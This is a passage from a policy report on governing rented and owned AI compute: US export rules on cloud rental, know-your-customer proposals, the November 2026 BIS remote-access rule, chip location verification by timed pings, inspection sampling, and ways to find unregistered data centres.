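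Southeast Asia has a large business of this kind, including Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese AI companies. It isn't known how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI leaves it out of its figures for China, so the estimate that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power understates what they can use.

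### How US law came to treat rental as a service

The legal distinction between buying and renting goes back to a letter that BIS wrote in January 2009, more than 13 years before the first US controls on AI chips. A company had asked whether export rules applied when it let customers store data or run programs on its computers over the internet. The company said it couldn't see what the customers were running.

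BIS (2009) said that export rules cover goods, software and technology that someone ships or transmits. A company that only provides computing capacity doesn't send the customer any of these, so the rules don't cover the service. BIS added that the provider didn't have to ask about the customer's nationality and wouldn't count as the exporter of results that a foreign customer sent abroad.

Under the opinion, a provider would still need to follow export rules if it sent the customer controlled software or unpublished manuals for using the system. It would also need a licence if it knew that its service would directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Knowing included being aware of a high probability that it would help in these ways. Treasury sanctions could apply separately.

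BIS also addressed a rule that seemed to restrict remote use. Companies could export some computers without a licence only if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria had no access to them, even remotely. BIS said this condition didn't apply to cloud computing when a customer's work could run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. That reasoning fits on-demand rental quite well, but it fits much less well when a customer takes over an entire cluster, because it is clear which machines the customer is using. The letter warned that different facts could lead to different obligations, but providers came to rely on its general principle.

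In November 2014, BIS extended the principle to software after another company asked about an online store whose customers used programs on its servers without downloading them. BIS reasoned in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that the customer sends in data and gets processed data back, so no software is exported, although technology might be. The same logic seems to cover a person abroad who queries an AI model on an American server, since only the answer leaves the country. A lawyer's summary for online software companies, DeButts (2014), counted this as BIS's third opinion on cloud services.

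These letters concerned particular business plans, and neither mentioned AI. Yet the position lasted until November 2026, when BIS narrowed it with a rule on remote access. The law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, before then, export controls didn't stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where the chips themselves would have needed a licence.

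### Why ownership still matters

With an ownership registry, officials at least know whom to ask. In the invented example, they could find lab A by calling X and Y, and lab B by then calling the reseller. Without the registry, they wouldn't know that Y existed. The calls work only if the companies answer truthfully and a law lets them discuss their customers, but calling is much easier than searching for lab A among all the companies in the world that might be renting chips.

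It is also easier to enforce the law against owners than against customers. A customer can be a new subsidiary in another country, with no staff or equipment for a regulator to reach, and it can move to another provider next month. The owner has a building, an electricity supply and expensive hardware, and will probably want to buy more American chips. The US government has used this advantage under its new rule by requiring Nscale, rather than ByteDance, to apply for a licence to continue the rentals in Norway and Iceland, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

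The owner can also reduce or stop a customer's access at any time. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to BIS, considered this a major advantage of rental over sale, because a company has no practical way to change how a buyer uses a chip once it has been exported. Providers already measure each customer's use for billing. Heim and Egan therefore advised against banning all Chinese rentals. They expected a ban to send customers to less regulated countries, encourage China to develop its own capabilities, and deprive the United States of a useful point of control.

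A provider's power to cut off a customer is weaker when it needs the customer's money. Nscale would have lost nearly three-quarters of its 2025 revenue by cutting off Spring, so it had a strong reason not to look for problems. A provider that saw only a reseller's account might have to disconnect all the reseller's customers to stop one of them. A customer that has finished training can also copy the model to its own computers, and closing the account after that won't get the model back.

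## Recording who uses rented compute

Officials who ask a chip owner about its customers can learn only what the owner has collected. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require providers to identify customers before a large rental starts and to keep that information in a form that officials can add to the chip registry.

Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account and must report some kinds of transaction. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar system for AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to require providers to check customers who rent enough compute to build the most advanced models, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones. Officials would set the threshold with industry's help and revise it as the technology changed. Egan and Heim hoped the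 scheme would give the government warning of sudden advances in AI and close the gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't buy.

The provider would record the customer's legal name, registration number and ultimate parent, and check them against official documents. For the rental in Norway, Nscale would have recorded Spring, of Singapore, as the customer and ByteDance, of Beijing, as its parent. Nscale would then have measured how much compute Spring used and reported the amount to the regulator once it passed a threshold. If Spring had been a reseller, its contract would have required it to run the same checks on its own customers and report the large ones.

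The registry could then list Spring as the user of 2,304 chips at Glomfjord and Nscale as their owner. On-demand customers have no fixed chips, so the registry has to record use by data centre, listing how many chips of each type a customer used there. This is enough to find large users. Officials can also use these counts to check the provider, because the chips its customers use, plus those it uses itself or leaves idle, should add up to the number installed at the site.

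### Measuring use from the bill

A provider can measure a customer's use without seeing its data or programs, since it already counts chip-hours for billing. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second at its 8-bit datasheet speed, so the European limit of 10^25 operations takes at least

10^25 / (1.979 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 1.4 million chip-hours

A customer that has used fewer hours than this almost certainly hasn't crossed the limit on those chips. At 40% of full speed, the same job takes 3.5 million chip-hours, or nearly $9 million at $2.50 per chip-hour.

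Chip-hours alone would flag many companies that train nothing. A chatbot that runs on 160 H100s all year also uses 1.4 million chip-hours. The number of chips a customer uses at once is a better sign of a large training run, but a regulator who asked only about the last day of each quarter would miss a customer that rented 5,000 H100s for one month between those dates. Providers could avoid both problems by reporting the highest number of chips each customer used at once and its total chip-hours since the last report.

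Neither figure shows what the chips were doing. A customer with 5,000 H100s might be training a language model, using a finished one to answer questions, or forecasting the weather, and the regulator would have to ask which.

### The 2024 draft rule and the Remote Access Security Act

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers in January 2024, based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks. The second was President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

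The draft would have required providers to collect every foreign customer's name, address, email, phone number, payment details and IP addresses, and to identify the customer's beneficial owners. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run similar checks. Providers would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

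The draft was both broader and narrower than Egan and Heim's proposal. It covered foreign accounts of any size, since a hacker may need only one server, and a provider would have had to ask all its customers where they were from to know which ones were foreign. But it exempted American customers from the checks, so the resulting records would have omitted OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent more compute than almost anyone.

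BIS had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training. It left the 2021 order in place, so BIS could in principle revive the customer checks, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

California came closer to a general scheme in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to check any customer, American or foreign, that rented enough compute to train one of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no such requirement.

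In Congress, the main proposal is the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to a chip as it controls the chip's export. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). The Senate would also have to pass it. The bill would not by itself create any record of users, but it would settle whether BIS may regulate rentals, which BIS opinions in 2009 and 2014 treated as a service outside export law.

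### Lists of remote users for the H200

The first US rule requiring the names of people renting AI chips came out in the same week. The rule, issued in January 2026, relaxed controls by allowing case-by-case approval of sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The buyer may be a Chinese cloud company, so BIS wanted to know who would be using the chips through it.

An exporter seeking a licence under this policy must describe the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures. It must also list the intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. The Bureau of Industry and Security set no minimum size, so such a user must be listed even if it plans to rent a single chip. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not have remote access.

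The rule also covers trained models. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter has to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer a model trained on them to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. This addresses a weakness of any rental record, since a customer can train a model, copy it to another company and close its account. Compliance would be very difficult to check, because bills don't show whether a model has been copied.

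BIS will get these names at second or third hand. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the condition as one that exporters must impose on the recipients of the chips, who then vet their own customers. Nvidia would rely on a Chinese cloud company to name its clients honestly. BIS says it will routinely confirm the information, but its officers can't inspect a Chinese data centre without Beijing's cooperation. The list also describes the users the buyer expects at the time the exporter applies, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it, though a cloud company may have quite different customers a year later.

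### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule BIS published on 19 November 2026 is the most important attempt so far to regulate rentals. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that it should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on buying chips. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

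According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it knows that they are for a data centre that will give a restricted customer access to a significant volume of computing power. BIS will decide each application case by case. It has not declared that renting out a chip is itself an export. A restricted customer is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. In January 2025, 22 countries were under such an embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

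"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

It takes fewer newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of roughly 59,000, so about 200 are enough. Running at 40% of their full 8-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than six months to reach the European limit of 10^25 operations, and over five years to reach California's 10^26. The BIS threshold is therefore well below what a leading developer needs. ByteDance's rental in Norway comes to about 91 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold.

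A provider can't stay under the threshold simply by spreading a customer across several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The firm suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Two sites that belong to one company but aren't linked would presumably each have their own limit of 758 H100s.

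Law firms also describe how to count customers differently. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power supplied to "companies" based in the restricted countries, which suggests that a data centre has to add its Chinese customers together. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity", which suggests that each customer is counted separately. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rented 100 H100s, the data centre would be over the threshold on the first reading and far below it on the second.

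#### What a provider has to know

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoided finding out. For example, an exporter would find it hard to deny knowledge if it sold 5,000 chips to a new Singaporean cloud company without asking why that company's only announced customer shares an address with a firm in Shenzhen. It would have a much stronger defence if it had asked reasonable questions and been told convincing lies.

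BIS says exporters and data centres must investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. This goes further than the ultimate-parent test for whether a licence is needed. Mr Chen might escape that test by owning Poplar Holdings himself, but a provider that did its checks properly would still have his name on file.

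The rule also covers indirect access through resellers. If Cloud X rents 5,000 H100s to a reseller and has good reason to think that most of them serve a Chinese developer, the rule applies even if the reseller is an American or Singaporean company. In effect, a careful provider will have to require customer checks in its contracts with resellers, much as the 2024 draft would have required.

BIS's rules also cover data centres that change customers after the chips arrive. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 2,000 H100s for a local bank, loses the contract and offers the chips to Alibaba. Whoever changes the customer, usually the owner or operator, needs a licence first, even if it took no part in the original export. Assembling the servers abroad doesn't remove this requirement, because BIS doesn't allow the exception that export law often makes for foreign products with a small proportion of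 American parts.

Data centres that already served restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions". This could be a serious threat to a neocloud that needs a steady supply of new Nvidia chips, but a minor one to a company that has already bought all it wants. In the rule, BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, so some providers may hesitate to apply for fear of admitting to a past violation.

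Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see, are exempt. The exemption makes sense because BIS is concerned with models that could help armies and spies, but it is hard to verify that a customer qualifies. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest recommender systems, and a provider that can't see its customer's programs can't easily tell whether 2,000 chips are ranking videos or training a language model.

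#### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send chips to these five countries, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Sales to buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if BIS receives reports on them. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the exempt companies file these reports monthly, while Morrison Foerster say whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them.

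BIS should therefore hear about almost every lawful new shipment of advanced chips to these five countries, through either a licence application or a report. This is a useful start to a chip registry for Southeast Asia, where Megaspeed built its business. But it leaves out the chips that were already there, and an exemption report concerns the buyer, so it may not cover the buyer's customers. If an American cloud company installed 10,000 chips in Johor and rented them all to a Thai developer, BIS might receive an accurate report that didn't mention the developer.

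### What BIS will learn about users

The customers in the next table are invented. In each case the provider knows who the customer is and obeys the rule.

| Customer and rental | H100s | Licence needed for the rental? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned developer, one data centre in Norway | 2,000 | Yes |
| Chinese-owned video app, same data centre, recommendations only | 2,000 | No |
| Chinese-owned developer, 700 at each of five unrelated providers | 3,500 | Probably not |
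| Chinese-owned developer, one data centre in Texas | 2,000 | Probably not |
| French developer, one data centre in Norway | 50,000 | No |

The chips in the Texan case are in the United States, where American officials can easily reach them. But nobody exports them, and BIS describes the new controls as covering computing power in foreign data centres. The Remote Access Security Act would probably let BIS close this gap, because its definition of remote access doesn't depend on which country the chip is in.

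The French case matters most to a regulator looking for unnoticed developers of powerful AI. Fifty thousand H100s at 40% of full speed would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month, and no one has to tell BIS about the customer, whether French, British, Indian or American. The rule is meant to keep computing power from particular countries, so it can't serve as a general record of large users.

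Even for Chinese customers, BIS learns only about rentals that someone applies for. A provider that turns away a Chinese developer has nothing to report, and the developer may then rent smaller amounts elsewhere.

The provider's own files will be more informative. A data centre abroad has to find out who owns each large customer to know whether it needs a licence. In most cases the owner will be French, British or Indian and the rule won't restrict the customer, but the data centre will still have done most of the checks that Egan and Heim wanted. A regulator with the legal right to collect the owners' names and the number of chips each customer rents could build a much more complete record with little extra work for the provider.

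### Adding the records together

Each provider sees only its own customers, so neither Cloud X nor Provider Y would know that lab A uses 80,000 chips in total. Providers are unlikely to exchange customer lists because they compete with each other and competition law would probably forbid it, so a regulator has to add up each customer's chips across providers.

Adding up the reports would count some chips twice. In the same example, Cloud X reports that the reseller has 5,000 chips, and the reseller reports that lab B has 5,000, but these are the same chips. The four reports add up to 90,000, although X and Y rent out only 85,000. If every reseller has to say whose chips it is renting out, officials can match its report to X's, remove X's entry for the reseller and keep the reseller's entry for lab B. A company like Microsoft, which uses some of the chips it rents from neoclouds and rents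 out others, would have to report the two numbers separately.

Matching customers across providers is also difficult, because a developer might sign with X through a Singaporean subsidiary and with Y through an Irish one. If both providers have correctly recorded the ultimate parent, officials can simply add up the compute rented from each. If one of them has accepted a false or incomplete answer, officials have to compare directors and addresses, as they do with owners. Providers also have some evidence that a chip registry lacks, such as the bank account used to pay the bill and the network addresses the customer's engineers log in from.

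Developers can avoid being reported by splitting their rentals among providers. If the reporting threshold is t chips, someone who rents just under t from each of k providers can use nearly k × t chips without a report. At a threshold of 758 H100s, a developer who rented 750 from each of seven providers would have 5,250, which is above the search threshold of 5,000, and no provider would report it to a regulator.

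Officials could respond by setting the reporting threshold lower than the search threshold. If providers reported every customer with 500 or more H100s, a developer renting 5,000 would have to use more than ten providers to avoid being reported. A single report would let officials ask the developer what else it rented. Splitting a training run among a dozen providers is also slow and awkward because the chips have to exchange data over ordinary long-distance links, although developers are getting better at it. It is easy to run a finished model across many providers, since each copy can answer questions without the others.

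There is also no obvious agency to hold the records. BIS deals with exports and has little reason to keep records on an American company that rents chips in Ohio. Abroad, a single rental may involve a Norwegian data centre, a British provider, a Singaporean customer and a Chinese parent, and each government could claim some of the information. BIS has responded by making foreign providers apply to Washington. Commerce has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, among other penalties. This approach may work for a rule about China, where the United States can use its control of the chip supply. Other governments would probably be less willing to let American officials collect the names of their own companies. They might accept a narrower arrangement in which each country totals its own providers' records and shares only the totals for groups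 above an agreed size.

### Privacy, cost and lost business

Privacy objections to KYC are strongest when the rules cover everyone. The 2024 draft would have required providers to collect the phone number and IP addresses of a foreign student who rented one chip for an afternoon. A threshold removes nearly all such cases. Renting 758 H100s at $2.50 an hour each costs about $1.4 million a month, so almost all customers above the threshold are companies.

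A record of users is more commercially sensitive than a record of owners, because a sudden jump from 5,000 chips to 50,000 may show that a developer has started training its next model. The record also shows who each provider's customers are, which its rivals would want to know. Officials could limit the harm by collecting the totals quarterly and giving few people access, but a regulator that wants to hear about a large training run before it finishes needs the figures sooner. Monthly reports seem a reasonable compromise, since a run that passes California's limit usually takes months.

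Providers would not have to inspect customers' data or programs, which banks, hospitals and AI developers most want to keep confidential. The exemption for recommender systems could weaken this protection somewhat, because a provider that wants to be sure its customer qualifies may start asking for evidence of what is running on the chips.

Checks cost little compared with large rentals. A $10,000 investigation into the owners of a new customer with 758 H100s would cost less than 1% of the first month's bill. Even a $20 check would be hard to justify for a customer that spends $50 a month, which is another argument for a threshold. The official estimates of the paperwork may be too low, though. For the H200 rule, BIS expected 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. Each application must now include a description of the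 buyer's KYC procedures and a list of its remote users.

Smaller providers will find the checks hardest, because they have fewer lawyers and often depend on a few customers. In August, before BIS issued the remote-access rule, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) predicted that such limits would increase the compliance burden on cloud providers and data-centre operators in Southeast Asia. A neocloud in Johor now has to understand American export law, the ownership of Chinese companies and its resellers' customers before it signs a large contract.

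American cloud companies reasonably feared that the 2024 draft would send foreign customers to competitors abroad, because it applied only to American providers. A German company that didn't want to hand over its owners' names could have rented the same Nvidia chips from a French cloud. The November rule largely avoids this by covering the chips whatever the provider's nationality, so a British provider in Norway is in the same position as an American one. Chinese customers can still rent from data centres that use Huawei's chips, but Huawei makes only a small share of the world's supply.

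To keep their names out of a provider's reports, some customers may buy chips instead of renting them. If the country has a chip registry, they will then appear in it as owners. This is a good reason to keep both records, because a developer would have to evade both to go unnoticed.

Providers will still lose business under the November rule, since BIS can refuse a licence. Nscale's agreements with Tencent, ByteDance and others now depend partly on US government approval. A scheme that only recorded users would cost providers far less. It might also produce more truthful records, because customers would have less reason to split up their rentals or lie about their parent companies if they risked only an entry in a confidential file rather than losing access to the chips.

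## Checking the registry against the physical world

A chip registry and a record of rented compute contain only what companies have reported. If Maple Cloud, the hypothetical Malaysian operator, reports 8,000 H100s in Johor, officials still need evidence that the chips exist and are there. They can get some of that evidence remotely by sending each chip a message and timing the reply.

### Timing a chip's reply

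In the most promising kind of location verification, a server at a known place asks the chip to sign a random number with its secret key, as in the registry's identity check, and times the reply. The time taken limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

greatest distance = signal speed × reply time / 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and a signal has to reach the chip and return, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which lowers the limit to about 100 km. A careful regulator would still use 150 km, since radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light.

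If a server in Singapore gets a reply from one of Maple's chips in two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km of the server. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 26 by fibre. The test doesn't show which building the chip is in, because the reply would take about as long if Maple moved the chip to another warehouse in Johor.

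A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy or the cable may take a roundabout route. The server therefore repeats the test and keeps the fastest reply. It also needs to be close to the chips, especially if they are near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out that the chips had been moved into China.

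IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that this method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to enforce export controls. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, chipmakers could add it with just a firmware update, so it could also cover chips already in data centres.

### CSET's assessment

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the main ways of locating a chip in its September 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*. It required each method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, described the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for CSET's newsletter.

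| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site and examines the chip | Yes |
| Timed ping | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The holder posts the chip to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The holder shows the chip on camera | No |
| Inventory software | The holder's systems list the chips they contain | No |
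| GPS | A receiver picks up satellite signals | No |
| Network topology | Software infers a location from the networks the chip connects to | No |

The rejected methods all fall short on security, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify. The 2023 CNAS plan relied on mailed chips, but a smuggler could bring a chip back from China for the inspection and return it afterwards. A holder could feed a GPS receiver false signals, and GPS works poorly inside data centres, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

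To compare pings and physical inspections, the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Pings also scale better, because a server can test a million chips almost as easily as a thousand, while inspectors have to travel. CSET therefore recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up on the leads.

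IAPS estimated that a simple system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, while CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Either way, the cost would probably be small compared with the value of the chips, since $1 million buys only about 30 H100s.

The main weakness of pings is the secret key, as Scher and Thiergart point out. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a computer in Johor to sign replies for a chip now in Shenzhen. Forwarding the messages to Shenzhen wouldn't work, because the extra distance would noticeably delay the replies. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests, but a regulator would have to tell millions apart.

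A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet can't reply. With a registry, a missing reply is still useful, because officials know that the chip exists and who held it last. If 7,900 of Maple's chips replied and 100 didn't, an inspector could take the identifiers of the missing 100 to Johor and ask to see those chips, to find out whether they were broken, in storage, or gone.

Someone also has to know where each chip is supposed to be. CSET wants a single organisation, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to be responsible for this even after a chip has changed hands several times. That organisation would need something very close to a chip registry. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. At first, companies could choose any method that met the criteria, and BIS could later require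 the one that worked best.

CSET concludes that location verification would improve enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling verification would deter. That uncertainty matters less when the aim is to find unnoticed holders, because officials need only a reason to contact someone.

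### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, is free software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Customers can also use it to prove each chip's identity and location, and the records feed into BIS audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*.

The system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025, and less if chips sold since then are included.

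Coverage should grow quickly now that Nvidia is making the tool compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that computing providers in the region had to join to become official Nvidia cloud partners. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. That would include the British company Nscale, but not American cloud companies or carmakers that buy chips for their own use, so the company with 50,000 chips in Texas still wouldn't have to join.

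It isn't clear how well Fleet Intelligence would work against a dishonest operator. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). An operator that had sold some of its chips could leave them out of the system. Nvidia could notice they were missing by comparing the system with its sales records, and it says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

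Nvidia can enforce its requirement by refusing to sell an operator any more chips. But it makes money from the customers it is checking, the kind of conflict of interest that CSET wants a third party to remove. A regulator that relied on Fleet Intelligence would also learn nothing about chips from Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, his version covered advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

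The act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December 2026, and the House could vote on it the same week. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would give BIS's November rule firmer legal support.

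The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass the measures within days. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had approved them the week before, and anger in both parties over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed had increased support. The measures were still not law on 9 December.

Even if the act passes, the checks may not be strict, because the House committee's version leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* defends this flexibility, arguing that audits suit data centres that stay offline for security. Rehman objects that the text calls only for "periodic" audits, so an operator might anticipate one and prepare. The department could still require surprise visits, since the wording doesn't rule them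 out.

### Inspecting a random sample

The formula that CNAS used to plan its inspections can be turned round to show what a given number of checks achieves. If a share f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors look for n chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one missing is about

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 2% of the registered chips are missing, 150 checks give inspectors about a 95% chance of detecting the shortfall. The next table gives the number of checks for other missing shares, for an example registry of a million chips.

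| Share missing | Chips missing out of a million | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 149 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

The same 150 checks would probably find a 2% shortfall among Maple's 8,000 chips (160 missing) or among 20 million chips nationwide (400,000 missing). But a diversion large enough to train a powerful model could be far less than 2% of the national total, and a national sample of 150 could easily miss it. Inspectors therefore need larger national samples or separate samples for the biggest holders.

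The formula works only if inspectors choose the chips at random from the registry. Suppose Maple has sold 160 of its 8,000 chips. If an inspector picks 150 identifiers at random from the registry and asks to see those chips, there will probably be at least one that Maple can't produce. Picking 150 chips at random from the racks would reveal nothing wrong, because only the 7,840 unsold chips are there to be picked.

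Inspectors can find undeclared chips by picking chips from the racks and checking whether their identifiers are in the registry. By the same formula, if 2% of the chips in the building are unregistered, 150 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Auditors make both kinds of check when they compare a company's stock with its books.

Operators also mustn't have much time to prepare for an inspection or know in advance which chips inspectors will ask for. A company with two data centres could drive chips from one to the other between visits. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting both on the same day. Scher and Thiergart suggest installing security cameras after the first count, so that inspectors can see whether any chips leave and don't have to count them all again.

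Short-notice inspections usually cost the operator little. If checking a chip takes an eight-chip server out of use for three hours, the operator loses about $60 in rent at $2.50 per chip-hour. Checking 150 chips in 150 different servers would cost about $9,000. The loss could be much larger if the servers belong to one large training run, because stopping a few may interrupt the rest. Inspectors could let the operator choose a time within a day or so, or check servers when the run pauses.

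Tamper-resistant identifiers matter because the formula holds only if inspectors notice whenever a chip they ask for is missing. If Maple could pass off a relabelled chip as the missing one half the time, a 2% shortfall would be as hard to find as a 1% shortfall, and the chance of catching it with 150 checks would drop from 95% to 78%. If relabelling always worked, inspectors would never find the shortfall. Identifiers backed by secret keys should stop ordinary relabelling, so that a modest sample is enough.

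### Finding sites that nobody registered

Pings and random samples cannot lead officials to a data centre whose chips were never registered. To find unregistered chips, Scher and colleagues propose monitoring power use, gathering open-source intelligence, making surprise inspections and encouraging whistleblowers, among other methods. How well each method works depends mainly on the size of the site.

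The next table gives rough figures for sites filled with H100s. It uses a price of about $31,000 per chip and a power draw of 1,470 watts per chip, which Epoch AI calculated for CoreWeave. The power figure includes other computing equipment but not cooling.

| H100s | Power without cooling | Price of the chips | Likely appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 MW | $3 million | A server room in an ordinary office building |
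| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | $31 million | A small factory |
| 5,000 | 7 MW | $155 million | A large factory or cold store |
| 20,000 | 29 MW | $620 million | A dedicated data centre |
| 100,000 | 147 MW | $3.1 billion | A large campus with its own substation |

#### Power and cooling

Electricity companies measure every large customer's consumption, so officials could ask them for a list of sites that use more than a certain amount of power. A data centre with 5,000 H100s, the search threshold, would use perhaps 9 MW with cooling. Many factories use more, but a busy data centre often draws a lot of power all night and at weekends, unlike most factories and offices. Officials could remove registered data centres and known factories from the list, then visit the remaining sites.

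Checking electricity records should work for sites with at least several thousand H100s, if the electricity company cooperates. A site with a few hundred would look like any other business. The method also becomes less sensitive as chips improve. About 2,000 Blackwell chips, which count as 5,000 H100-equivalents, need only around 4 MW, excluding cooling. An owner with its own gas generators wouldn't show up in the electricity records, though the gas supplier would know about such a large customer.

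#### Satellite images

Satellite images work best for finding much bigger sites. Epoch AI uses them, along with building permits, to track the world's largest data centres, partly by examining the cooling equipment outside. A new 100 MW campus, which could hold nearly 70,000 H100s, is hard to miss because it needs large buildings, a substation and long rows of cooling units. Analysts can also watch the construction, which may give a regulator many months' warning before the chips arrive.

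Images are probably still useful at around 20,000 H100s if the owner has put up a dedicated building. They are much less useful at 5,000, because a company could install that many in an existing warehouse. The clearest sign from above might then be half a dozen large chillers on the roof, which supermarket warehouses also have. Analysts can use an image to check an address if they already have a suspicious electricity bill for it, but they would have little chance of finding the warehouse by searching images of a whole country. Scher and Thiergart also warn that secret data centres may be difficult to detect.

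#### Customs and purchase records

Customs and purchase records can reveal much smaller holdings, because even one eight-chip server costs around $250,000 and usually comes with an invoice. In *Covert Compute*, a report for C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips into China. One route involved purchases by universities, while Megaspeed operated on a much larger scale, with $4.6 billion of imports.

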